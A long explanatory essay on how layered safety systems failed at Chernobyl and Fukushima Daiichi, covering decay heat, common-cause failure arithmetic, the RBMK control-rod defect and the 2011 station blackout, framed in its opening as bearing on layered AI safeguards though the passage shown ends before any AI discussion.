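# Why backup safety systems failed at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and what that implies for AI

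## How backup safety systems are meant to work

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, on Japan's Pacific coast, are the only two accidents at the top level of the international scale for nuclear events. Both plants had several safety systems, each meant to cover for the failure of another. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown system raised the reactor's power in its first seconds of operation. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled most of the backup power. Both accidents raise the question of how a plant with several safety systems can lose all of them. The question also applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers rely on several safeguards at once, such as training, filters, monitoring and human review.

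Understanding why the backup safety systems failed at Chernobyl and Fukushima requires knowing what a reactor's safety systems are for and why engineers expect several imperfect systems to be very reliable together.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom and splits it in two, and the fragments fly apart and heat the fuel around them. Each split also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. When exactly one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another fission, the power stays level. Operators adjust the power with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons. In most designs, water carries the heat away from the fuel, and steam drives a turbine. To stop the chain reaction in an emergency, the operators or an automatic system insert all the control and safety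 rods within seconds, which is called a scram.

The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive fragments left over from fission give off heat as they decay into more stable atoms. Engineers call this decay heat, and control rods have no effect on it. In a reactor that has been running for a long time, it amounts to roughly 6 to 7% of full power in the first second after shutdown, between 1 and 1.5% after an hour, and about 0.5% after a day.

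A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat starts near 200 megawatts. A day later it is still about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level falls, and the fuel is uncovered and eventually melts. The decay heat also declines more slowly over time, and after a week it is still around a quarter of 1% of the reactor's full heat output. A shut-down reactor therefore needs a supply of water for days and weeks, and usually electricity to pump it.

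The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, divides the work of safety systems into three jobs: stopping the reaction, cooling the fuel and containing the radioactivity. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA traced all nuclear accidents to a failure in at least one of these.

Stopping the reaction takes seconds, and little more has to happen once the rods are in. Cooling has to continue long afterward. Containment depends largely on solid barriers. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel material itself, the metal tubes that hold it, the closed circuit that carries the cooling water, and the containment structure around all of these. Losing cooling endangers containment even if every barrier was sound at the start, because melting fuel destroys the first two barriers and the heat and pressure that follow threaten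 the others.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one component or system that can do the same safety job, so that one can fail without harm. A plant that needs one emergency diesel generator to run its cooling pumps may install three. This protects well against random faults, such as a worn starter motor or a blocked fuel line.

Diversity means using different designs or principles to do the same job. A plant might have one cooling pump with an electric motor and another that runs on steam from the reactor. If the electricity fails, or if all electric motors of that type share a manufacturing defect, the steam-driven pump may still work.

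Both are ways to achieve a third property, independence, which means that the failure of one safeguard does not make the failure of another more likely. Independence is much harder to see than the number of generators in a plant, because it depends on what the generators share, such as a room, a fuel supplier, a cooling-water intake or a maintenance crew with a mistaken manual. When a shared cause makes several safeguards fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure, or a common-mode failure.

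*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, gives different remedies for different shared causes of failure. It recommends physical separation and structural protection against hazards such as fire and flooding. A single flood can disable two generators in the same basement, even if they are different makes. The report recommends diversity, or meeting the same need through a different function, against errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Identical generators can share a design fault even if they are in separate buildings.

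Engineers also design some systems to be fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power or signal should leave them in a state assumed to be safe. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current fails, the magnets release the rods, gravity pulls them into the core, and the reaction stops.

A fail-safe design depends on an assumption about which state is safe. Suppose a valve closes automatically when it loses power. This is safe if the danger is a leak of radioactive steam, but not if the same pipe carries steam that a backup cooling system needs. The designer has to choose the valve's default position in advance, and that choice suits some accidents better than others. Cooling is also harder to make fail-safe than control rods are, because most cooling systems have to keep running, and they tend to stop when they lose power.

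### The design basis and the five levels of defence

Engineers cannot design a plant to withstand every conceivable event, so they choose a set of events, each with an assumed severity, that it must withstand. This set is called the design basis. They group events that would affect the plant in similar ways and take the most demanding case from each group, such as the break of a main coolant pipe or the accidental withdrawal of a control rod. They must then show that the safety systems can cope with each of these cases, and with earthquakes and floods of an assumed size.

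This kind of demonstration shows that the plant can survive a flood of the assumed height, but it may show nothing about a flood two metres higher. The 1996 advisory group accepted that there could be no guarantee against conditions worse than the design basis. After the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded the plant's design basis, the IAEA's safety group wrote in *Reactor and Spent Fuel Safety in the Light of the Accident* (2012) that "despite all the design improvements that we conceive, systems still fail."

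The nuclear industry relies on defence in depth, which means using successive layers of protection so that when one fails, the next can take over. The layers range from preventing faults to limiting harm after an accident. Early versions had three levels, the last of which was meant to control accidents that the designers had foreseen. In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. That accident and research on how severe accidents develop led the industry to plan also for accidents that the first three levels failed to control. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scheme now has five levels.

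| Level | Purpose | Main means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Wide safety margins, proven materials, trained staff |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and protection systems | Pressure relief valves, automatic limits on power |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety systems and accident procedures | Emergency cooling after a pipe break |
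| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management | Filtered vents, cooling with any available fresh water |
| 5 | Limit harm from a large release of radioactivity | Emergency response outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, controls on food |

Prevention comes first because engineers know well how a plant behaves in normal operation, and its behaviour becomes less predictable the further it departs from that. By level 4, staff may be using equipment for purposes its designers never intended. However, most severe accidents develop slowly enough for people to work out what has happened and restore some of what has failed. The advisory group said that accident management must not be an excuse for poor design at the earlier levels, and that a plant could not keep running without one element of its defences just because the others remained.

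This approach relies on the levels being independent, which the IAEA called a key element of it. If a generator fails at level 3, level 4 should still work. But level 4 measures may also need electricity, working instruments or a road that trucks can use, and a large external event can disrupt all of these at once. The group pointed out in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and at the same time disable the means of coping with it. It also said that plants needed additional measures for multiple failures, including complete loss of the electrical supply and loss of the body of water that absorbs a plant's heat.

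The international guidance described the danger in general terms fifteen years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. It left each country to decide how large a flood to plan for, and IAEA standards do not bind member states by default.

A few failures also have no feasible independent second layer. The usual example is a sudden rupture of the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. For these, the advisory group relied on several precautions against the failure itself, including careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength. This is weaker than having a second layer, and the group presented it that way, as a fallback for cases where an independent layer isn't feasible.

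The method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the scheme's five levels. The agency revised its design standard after Fukushima Daiichi, as it explained in a guide to applying the standard (IAEA, 2016). In a training course on the revised standard, it emphasized independence between the levels, mainly between levels 3 and 4 (IAEA, 2024).

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

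Redundancy can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators, any one of which could run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. A fourth generator would reduce that to one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that hits all three. The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, sets it out in a handbook for its risk analysts. The model splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

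Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that a component suffers alone. The second covers failures that strike the whole group at once, and β is their share of the total. For a group of three, the probability that all fail is then, to a close approximation:

[(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The second is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The shared cause therefore accounts for almost all of the system's probability of failure, which is about 500 times the probability calculated for independent generators. For a different number of generators, only the exponent in the formula changes.

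| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The second generator greatly reduces the chance of total failure, the third reduces it a little more, and the fourth reduces it by less than a fifth of 1%. Halving β to 2.5% would bring the figure for three generators down to about one in 4,000. With β still at 5%, a fourth generator would help much more if it had its own fuel, cooling and location, so that the shared cause could not affect it. If it also failed once in 100 attempts, the chance of losing all four would be about one in 200,000. The beta-factor calculation therefore shows that adding identical backups soon provides almost no extra protection, even when they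 do no harm. Some scholars of accidents go further and argue that added safeguards can create new dangers.

The beta-factor model is crude because it covers only single failures and failures of the whole group. According to the NRC, the companies that run US plants have mostly replaced it with a more detailed version, the Multiple Greek Letter model. The NRC itself uses the Alpha Factor model, whose parameters analysts can calculate directly from records of past failures. The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough.

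Refinements to the beta-factor model can lower the estimated failure rate, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The Multiple Greek Letter model adds a second parameter, γ, the probability that a cause which has already disabled two generators will also disable the third. If γ is 1, the result is the same as in the beta-factor model. If γ is one half, all three generators in the example fail about once in 3,900 attempts, which is still about 250 times as often as one in a million.

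A more serious difficulty is the value of β, which was chosen here only for illustration. In a separate report, NRC staff warned that modelling uncertainties could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure, making a system look less reliable than it is. But the 1996 advisory group considered common-cause effects hard to quantify at all, along with external hazards, software reliability and the influence of safety culture, which is the priority an organisation and its staff give to safety in practice.

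A weakness shared by backup generators can go unnoticed partly because joint failures are so rare. An operator can check a claim that one generator fails once in 100 attempts by starting it a few hundred times. Engineers multiply the rates for three such generators to estimate that all three will fail together once in a million attempts, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Operators can't check that estimate by testing, because even if they tested all three every week, the average wait for a joint failure would be around 19,000 years. If a shared weakness raised the chance to one in 2,000, the average wait would still be 38 years, which is about the working life of a plant. A plant could well operate for its whole life without a joint failure and still have the weakness.

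Routine tests would miss some shared causes. If three generators stand in the same basement, a flood that fills it will stop all of them, even if common causes accounted for an average of only 5% of past failures (β = 5%). The formula also assumes that a failed safeguard does nothing, so it leaves out cases where a safety system could respond and make the accident worse.

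## Chernobyl: a shutdown system that raised the power

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986 an operator at Chernobyl's Unit 4 pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods began to move down into the core. Three seconds later the reactor's power had more than doubled. Within about ten seconds the tubes that held its fuel were bursting.

The standard technical account of the accident is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which engineers usually call INSAG-7. It revised a 1986 account that had put most of the blame on the operators. It also reprints a 1991 report by a commission that N. A. Shteynberg led for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The agency and the commission agree on most but not all points.

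### How steam raises the power of an RBMK

Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design that produced 3,200 megawatts of heat and 1,000 of electricity. Its core was a cylinder of graphite blocks, 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes, called fuel channels, ran through the graphite and held the uranium. Water flowed up through them and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines.

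Neutrons leave a fission too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so something has to slow them down. In most reactors the cooling water does this, so if it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect on them is to absorb some. If the water boils away, the graphite still slows the neutrons but fewer are absorbed, which leaves more to split uranium.

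Engineers measure such changes as reactivity. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, the reactivity is:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

A reactor's power is steady when its reactivity is zero, rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Engineers call steam bubbles in the coolant "voids", and the void coefficient is how much reactivity changes for a given change in the proportion of steam. If this coefficient is positive, a rise in power makes more steam, which adds reactivity and raises the power further.

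How fast the power rises depends on the delayed neutron fraction, β. Nearly all neutrons appear at the instant of fission, but a small share, β, come from fission fragments that decay seconds or tens of seconds later. This share is about 0.65% for uranium-235 and lower in used fuel, which contains plutonium. When the reactivity is below β, the chain reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, so the power climbs slowly enough for people or machines to respond. Above β, the immediate neutrons are enough by themselves, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

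According to calculations that the IAEA cited, losing all the coolant would change an RBMK's reactivity by about −2β with a fresh load of fuel, but by +4β to +5β once the reactor had settled into steady refuelling. A fresh core contained some 240 fixed absorbers, which offset the surplus reactivity of new fuel and caught many of the neutrons that missing water would have absorbed. As the fuel burned, operators removed these absorbers to extract more energy from each load. The water then accounted for more of the remaining absorption, so losing it had a larger effect. At Chernobyl's Unit 1, the measured steam effect rose from −0.16β with 215 absorbers in the core to +4.9β with 39, and Unit 4 had one absorber left in April 1986.

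The designers had expected a milder effect from losing coolant. They calculated that a total loss would first add 2β of reactivity and then, as the channels filled with steam, reduce reactivity until the reactor shut itself down. They therefore did not examine how to shut it down after a coolant leak.

In normal operation, other effects offset the steam's tendency to raise the power. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, for example, and near full power the combined effect was to slightly counteract any rise in power. The Shteynberg commission found no measurements or calculations of the void coefficient below half power. On the night of the accident the reactor was at about 6% of full power, and the combined effect was to amplify any rise.

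### Xenon and a core too large to watch

Reactors also produce a gas, xenon-135, that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Little of it comes directly from fission. Most forms when another fission product, iodine-135, decays over several hours. Mercier et al. (2021), who built simplified models of the accident partly for teaching, described the process with two equations:

dY/dt = γΣΦ − λY

dX/dt = λY − (μ + σΦ)X

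Y is the concentration of iodine, X is the concentration of xenon, and Φ is the density of the neutron flow. In the first equation, fission produces iodine, which decays at rate λ. Σ measures how readily the fuel undergoes fission, and γ is the iodine yield, about 6.4 atoms per 100 fissions. In the second equation, decaying iodine turns into xenon, which disappears by decaying at rate μ and by absorbing neutrons (the term σΦX).

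Suppose an operator halves the power. The supply of neutrons that destroy xenon halves at once, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into xenon at nearly the old rate for hours. Xenon accumulates and pushes the power down further. The operator has to withdraw control rods to hold the power steady.

Xenon also builds up unevenly. An RBMK core is so large that the chain reaction in one region has little influence on distant regions, so operators had to manage it almost like several reactors. Below 10% of full power, the control system's detectors inside the core did not work. The remaining detectors were outside the core at mid-height, so they could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. The IAEA said that operators in this situation relied largely on experience and intuition, and might have to make up to 1,000 control adjustments an hour.

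Mercier et al. tested how hard such a core is to hold steady by simulating 40 hours of automatic control using only rods that enter from above. The average neutron flow swung between 58% and 140% of its starting value, even though they assumed that a rise in power slightly reduced reactivity. The flow was steadier when they also used rods that enter from below.

### The graphite under the rods

Unit 4 had 211 control and safety rods, whose upper parts contained boron to absorb neutrons. All but 24 entered from above, and most of these had a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. As a rod came out, the displacer took the place of water that would otherwise have filled the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer gave the rod a wider range of control.

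When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite displacer hung in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. In a scram from this position, the absorber entered the top of the core, where there were few neutrons, so it had little effect at first. Meanwhile, the graphite moved down and pushed out the water at the bottom, which added reactivity there.

The rods were also slow, because they fitted closely in water-filled channels and the water resisted their movement. They moved at 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in. At that speed, the graphite took about three seconds to displace the water beneath it.

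Where the reactor's power was concentrated determined whether it gained or lost reactivity overall in those seconds. Mercier et al. tested this by simulating individual neutrons in a block of seven fuel channels and two rod channels. With no xenon, inserting the rods from the top position reduced reactivity by 344 hundred-thousandths. With heavy xenon in the upper half of the core, the same movement increased it by 396 hundred-thousandths, which is more than half of β. Neutrons could not escape sideways from the simulated block, and the simulation assumed a simpler distribution of xenon than the one investigators reconstructed for Unit 4, where the poisoning was worst in the middle. The simulation is therefore good evidence that xenon can reverse the effect of a scram, but weaker evidence of how large the reversal was that night.

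The effect of a scram also depended on how many rods were already in the core. The Shteynberg commission cited calculations that count partly inserted rods as equivalents of standard ones. With the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, a scram quickly removed a lot of reactivity. With 15, it removed less than β in the first six seconds. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The reactor had the equivalent of about 8 rods in the core when the operator pressed the button.

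The designers used the same rods for routine control and emergency shutdown, so the two functions were not independent. When operators pulled out rods to compensate for xenon, a normal part of their job, they also weakened the emergency shutdown.

### The test

The experiment that preceded the accident was a test of backup power. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, and the RBMK's designers wanted to use that energy to run the main pumps briefly if the plant lost outside electricity. The Shteynberg commission said the plant should have tested this before Unit 4 went into operation in December 1983. Engineers had tried it at Chernobyl in 1982, 1984 and 1985. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, the voltage had fallen too quickly in the 1985 test, and the engineers now had new voltage regulators to try.

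The plan was to reduce the reactor's heat output to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts, stop the steam to the turbine and see how long its generator could run four of the main pumps. Operators began reducing power at about 01:00 on 25 April, just before the unit was due to shut down for maintenance. By 04:00 the reactor was at half power. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test procedure required, to keep it from injecting water by mistake.

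The grid controller in Kiev then asked for a postponement because the region needed the electricity. The reactor stayed at half power until 23:10 with its emergency cooling system disconnected. The IAEA put this period at about 11 hours, but according to the operating log, the delay lasted nine hours and the cooling system had been disconnected for a little over 11 hours when the accident happened.

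At 00:28 on 26 April, the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, around 1% of the normal level. The 1986 account attributed the drop to operator error. According to later Soviet evidence, the cause was unknown, possibly a fault in the control equipment, although the Shteynberg commission also wrote that the engineer at the controls had been too slow to correct an imbalance.

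It is unclear whether the rules allowed the staff to raise the power again. The staff needed the equivalent of 30 rods in the core to restart after a brief shutdown from less than half power, but not if the power had only been reduced. The procedures defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power, but didn't specify whether this meant the heat output, which had fallen to 30 megawatts, or the neutron reading, which had fallen to zero.

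The operators decided to raise the power. Xenon was accumulating, there was less steam in the core and the graphite was cooling, all of which reduced reactivity, so they had to withdraw more and more control rods. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts and could get no higher. They went ahead with the test at that level, well below the planned minimum. The IAEA severely criticized this decision, saying that staff who find that a test can't proceed as planned should stop until someone has properly evaluated the changes.

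At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started the seventh and eighth main pumps. The test procedure called for all eight, so that four would still have outside power when the turbine slowed. The extra flow further reduced the steam in the core, so they had to withdraw more control rods. With the extra flow, water also entered the core only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small rise in power could now make steam starting near the bottom of the channels.

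At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine, and four of the pumps began to slow. The emergency shutdown, or scram, began 36 seconds later.

### The safeguards that the operators bypassed

The first Soviet account listed several protection systems that the operators had switched off, and it treated some of these actions as major causes of the accident. The IAEA reexamined the actions in 1992 and found that most had been permissible and had not affected the accident.

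| Safeguard or limit | What the operators did | Did the rules allow it? | Did the IAEA think it mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it for over 11 hours | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, which they had | No, but it showed a poor safety culture |
| Turbine trip, a scram when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Yes, the rules required this at low power | No, the scram might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
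| Steam-drum protection, a scram when the water level drops | Left it set to act at a lower level | Technically no | No, the lower setting still worked |
| Operating reactivity margin, a minimum of 15 rods | Ran with about 8 | No | Yes, it increased the effect of steam and made the scram dangerous |
| Main pumps | Ran all eight, some above their flow limit | Eight pumps, yes; the excess flow, no | Yes, it left the water close to boiling |
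| Reactor power | Ran the test at 200 megawatts | The operating rules did, the test procedure did not | Yes, it contributed to making the reactor highly unstable |

The Shteynberg commission disagreed with the agency about emergency cooling and counted the system's disconnection as a violation. One of the plant's procedures required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was above 100°C, but another let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start. The commission agreed that the disconnection had no effect on the accident. It was less critical of the use of eight pumps, and thought the extra flow had, if anything, hindered the runaway.

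NEI Magazine concluded that blocking the turbine trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds, although according to the 1986 account the trip would have saved the reactor. The trip would have ordered a scram as soon as the turbine stopped, when the rods and xenon were in much the same state as at the actual scram half a minute later. A list of disabled safeguards can therefore be misleading, because restoring a safeguard only helps if the action it triggers is safe.

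The agency still thought that both the operators and the written procedures were too lax about disabling protection systems. Operators could disable these systems by connecting a wire between accessible terminals.

### A safety limit with no alarm

The breach that mattered most was of the limit on the operating reactivity margin, which is the reactivity the core would gain if every control and safety rod were withdrawn. The plant measured this margin in standard rods. At full power it was supposed to be 26 to 30 rods. Running with fewer than 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately.

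The operators had no dial that showed the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from some 4,000 measurements, which took 10 to 15 minutes. An operator could also read the positions of the partly inserted rods, correct each reading for an uneven scale and add them up. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and no automatic system responded. In the last minutes before the test, the margin could change faster than the computer could report it. The figure of 8 rods comes from a calculation made at the Smolensk plant after the accident, using Chernobyl data recorded at 01:22:30.

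The margin had already dropped below the limit once. At 07:10 on 25 April the computer calculated it at 13.2 rods, and the reactor kept running. The engineer on duty noted in the log that the calculation was unreliable because it left out 12 of the automatic rods. The procedures did not cover that case. By 23:10 the margin was back at 26, so the long wait at half power does not by itself explain the shortage of rods two hours later. The fall to 30 megawatts and the attempt to recover from it seem to have caused most of the shortage.

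The operators also misunderstood what the margin was for. They had correctly learned that they needed enough rods in the core to keep the power evenly spread. But nobody had told them that a low margin also strengthened the steam effect and could make a scram raise the power, even though the rod defect had been discovered in 1983. They would therefore have expected running below the limit to make the reactor harder to control, but they would still have expected a scram to shut it down if they lost control.

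Even a margin of 15 would not have guaranteed a safe shutdown. The margin measures how much absorption is in the core but not where it is. A rod works quickly in a scram only if its absorbing tip is already where there are plenty of neutrons, and rods in good or bad positions could give the same margin. The IAEA therefore questioned the whole concept of the margin. It concluded that the low margin had left the rods "not only ineffective but also destructive".

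The Shteynberg commission saw the missing alarm as part of a broader habit. The RBMK's designers had several times relied on the operator for protection that could have been automated. For example, operators had to switch the steam-drum trip between its two levels by hand. The designers had decided not to automate this because fluctuating water levels would have caused unwanted shutdowns.

### A containment for two broken channels

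The RBMK had separate compartments instead of a single strong building around the reactor and its cooling circuit. Each compartment was meant to hold the steam from a break inside it, but some parts of the circuit lay outside the compartments. The core sat in its own enclosure under a 2,000-tonne cover plate. Pipes led from this enclosure to pools of water below, where escaping steam would condense.

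These pipes were wide enough to carry away the steam from about two fuel channels bursting at once. If more burst, the pressure would lift the cover plate. The fuel channels passed through the plate and were welded to it, so lifting it would tear apart all the channels that were still intact.

At 01:23:49, nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, instruments registered rising pressure in the enclosure. The Shteynberg commission thought that serious damage to three or four fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods inside the channels, would have been enough to start what followed. The plate shifted and jammed the control rods about halfway down. The cooling circuit lost pressure through the broken channels, and the remaining water turned to steam throughout the core, producing the full effect of losing the coolant, several times β. Mercier et al. estimated with a very simple model that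 the burst of fission released 165 gigajoules, about as much heat as the reactor produced in 50 seconds at full power. An explosion threw the plate aside and destroyed the structure above it.

This was a common-cause failure of all three basic safety functions. When a few channels burst, they stopped the rods, destroyed the cooling circuit and opened the containment. The emergency cooling system would not have started automatically even if the operators had left it connected, because its sensors were in the sealed pipe compartments and the break was in the core.

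Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building. The commission said that this violated the principle of several barriers, but that nobody had done the research needed to show how much a containment would have reduced the consequences of an explosion like this.

### What started the power surge

Investigators have never settled what started the power surge. In one explanation, the pumps slowed and less water flowed through the core, so boiling spread up from the bottom of the channels and the steam added reactivity. The power was already climbing when the operator pressed the scram button, and the scram came too late or made the surge worse. The 1986 Soviet account gave roughly this explanation, without mentioning the effect of the graphite. In the other explanation, the reactor was stable until the scram, and the rods started the surge.

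The instrument records favour the control rods as the cause of the power surge. During the 36 seconds between the closing of the turbine valves and the scram, the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%. The Shteynberg commission found no increase in power in that time, and nothing else that called for action. Soviet and American modellers both calculated that the extra steam from the reduced flow had added negligible reactivity. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, compared 13 proposed causes, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and a burst pipe, with the recorded data. It found that only the displacer effect was consistent with the data.

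The commission could not find out why the operator pressed the button. Mercier et al. wrote that the operators had seen the power rising, which does not fit the commission's reading of the records. They also allowed that the loss of four pumps might have been the initiating event. They described the pumps as stopping suddenly, but the recorded fall in flow was gradual.

The main objection to the scram explanation came from the institute that had designed the reactor. In a 1990 study, the institute accepted that the rods had pushed the power into the lower part of the core, but calculated that the surge was too small to damage the fuel. It concluded that something else must have contributed, such as a disturbance in the pumps or boiling at the inlet. The commission rejected this conclusion because the calculations were too sensitive to their starting data. Another team had found that changing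 the assumed initial power distribution by 20% could raise the rate of power increase from 400 to 1,000 megawatts per second, and the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of failure from 5 to 40.

That argument also weakens the case for the scram as the cause, since models this sensitive can't prove that the rods were a sufficient cause either. Better data won't become available, because the plant's recording program logged the positions of only 9 of the 211 rods, did not record the reactor's power directly, and had stopped three times in the last hour. The remaining evidence for the rods is mainly the timing, which is strong evidence but not proof.

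The IAEA judged that the scram probably contributed decisively and that steam produced as the coolant flow fell probably played some part. It then questioned whether the exact trigger mattered, because in the reactor's state a pump failure, a crack in one fuel channel or a faulty weld near the bottom of the core could have set off the same accident. This is a reasonable position for preventing another accident, since removing any one trigger would have left the others, and all of them depended on the same large steam effect.

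An RBMK could reach such a state without any violations by the operators. The Shteynberg commission described a case in which a reactor is running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when a disturbance makes the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts. The procedures allowed the reactor to stay at that level indefinitely. After about an hour, xenon could have reduced the margin to less than 15 rods. The rules then required an immediate shutdown, which the commission thought could have had the same result as the one on 26 April.

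## Fukushima Daiichi: one flood disabled the backups

The emergency shutdown worked at Fukushima Daiichi. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the shaking, and control rods went into the three running reactors and stopped the fission. The staff then needed electricity to remove the decay heat. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami left them with almost none.

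The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its six units were boiling water reactors, in which the cooling water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine. Units 1, 2 and 3 were at full power. Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection and refuelling, and Unit 4's fuel was in a storage pool at the top of its building.

### Where the electricity came from

Seven power lines connected the plant to the grid, but six came from the same substation, and one row of 22 pylons carried four of those. One line was already out of use for maintenance, and the earthquake cut off the other six. It damaged switches, caused electrical arcs at the pylons and brought down a pylon that carried both lines to Units 5 and 6. The IAEA concluded that the supply formally met its standard for redundancy but that the lines were not very independent of each other.

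The plant was designed to cope with losing grid power. Of the 13 emergency diesel generators, one was out of service for inspection, and the other 12 started automatically. They were still running when the first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27. That wave was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls, designed by TEPCO for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second wave arrived at about 15:36 and reached 14 to 15 metres.

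| Equipment | Location | Cooling | What disabled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven grid lines | Six from one substation, one from another | Not applicable | Earthquake |
| Generators 1A, 1B, 2A, 3A, 3B and 4A | Basements of turbine buildings | Seawater | Flooding of the generators (4A was already out of service) |
| Generators 2B and 4B | Ground floor of a shared building | Air | Flooding of their switchboards in the basement |
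| Generators 5A and 5B | Basement of a turbine building | Seawater | Flooding of the seawater pumps |
| Generator 6A and Unit 6's extra generator | Basement of an annex to the reactor building | Seawater | Flooding of the seawater pumps |
| Generator 6B | Ground floor of a separate building | Air | Nothing |
| High-voltage switchboards | Throughout the plant, mostly on lower floors | Not applicable | Flooding, except for three in Unit 6's reactor building |
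| Batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4 | Basements of turbine buildings | Not applicable | Flooding, within about 15 minutes |
| Batteries of Unit 3 | Between the basement and ground floor | Not applicable | Ran down after more than a day |
| Batteries of Units 5 and 6 | Basements, with their control panels a level higher | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Seawater pumps of all six units | Shoreline, 4 metres above reference sea level | Not applicable | Flooding and debris |

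Seven of the 13 generators stayed dry, but only one could still supply power. The four seawater-cooled generators of Units 5 and 6 stayed dry because their air intakes were above the flood, but they stopped because their cooling pumps on the shore had failed. Generators 2B and 4B were also dry and needed no seawater, but their electricity ran through switchboards in the flooded basement of the same building.

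TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s. It chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, so the plant's mix of cooling methods was partly accidental. The IAEA found that the plant had some diversity in its generators' cooling and elevation, but that nobody had applied it systematically. A thorough study of common-cause failures could have revealed the danger of a flood.

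Losing the switchboards also made it harder to use power from outside. Units 1 to 5 could not have distributed electricity to their high-voltage equipment even if the grid had come back at once. The first truck with a mobile power supply arrived at about 22:00 that evening, and 23 were on site by 10:15 the next morning. But workers had few undamaged places to connect them, and did not get power from a truck to Unit 1's equipment until 15:30 on 12 March, when they used a surviving transformer in Unit 2.

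Units 1 to 5 were now in a station blackout: they had lost all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from their own generators. TEPCO had written its procedures for this on the assumption that batteries would keep the instruments and controls working for about eight hours. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the batteries failed too, and the operators had no written instructions for that. In 2015 the IAEA thought that most of the world's operating reactors probably had the same gap, because designers had not had to consider a total loss of electrical power.

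The flood submerged the motors of the seawater pumps, so the plant's normal emergency cooling could not have carried heat to the sea even with electricity. The steam-driven and gravity-driven systems in Units 1 to 3 could release heat elsewhere for a time, so the course of the accident depended mainly on how long each one kept working.

### Unit 1's isolation condenser

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of colder water outside the containment, condensed, and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank boiled off into the air. The system had two such loops and enough water for eight to ten hours. It needed electricity only to control and move its valves.

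Both loops started automatically at 14:52. They cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped them at 15:03 to stay below 55°C an hour, a limit meant to protect the steel reactor vessel from stress. The operators then used a single loop, turning it on and off three times between 15:17 and 15:34 with a valve on the pipe that returned water to the reactor. The valve was closed when the second wave arrived a couple of minutes later.

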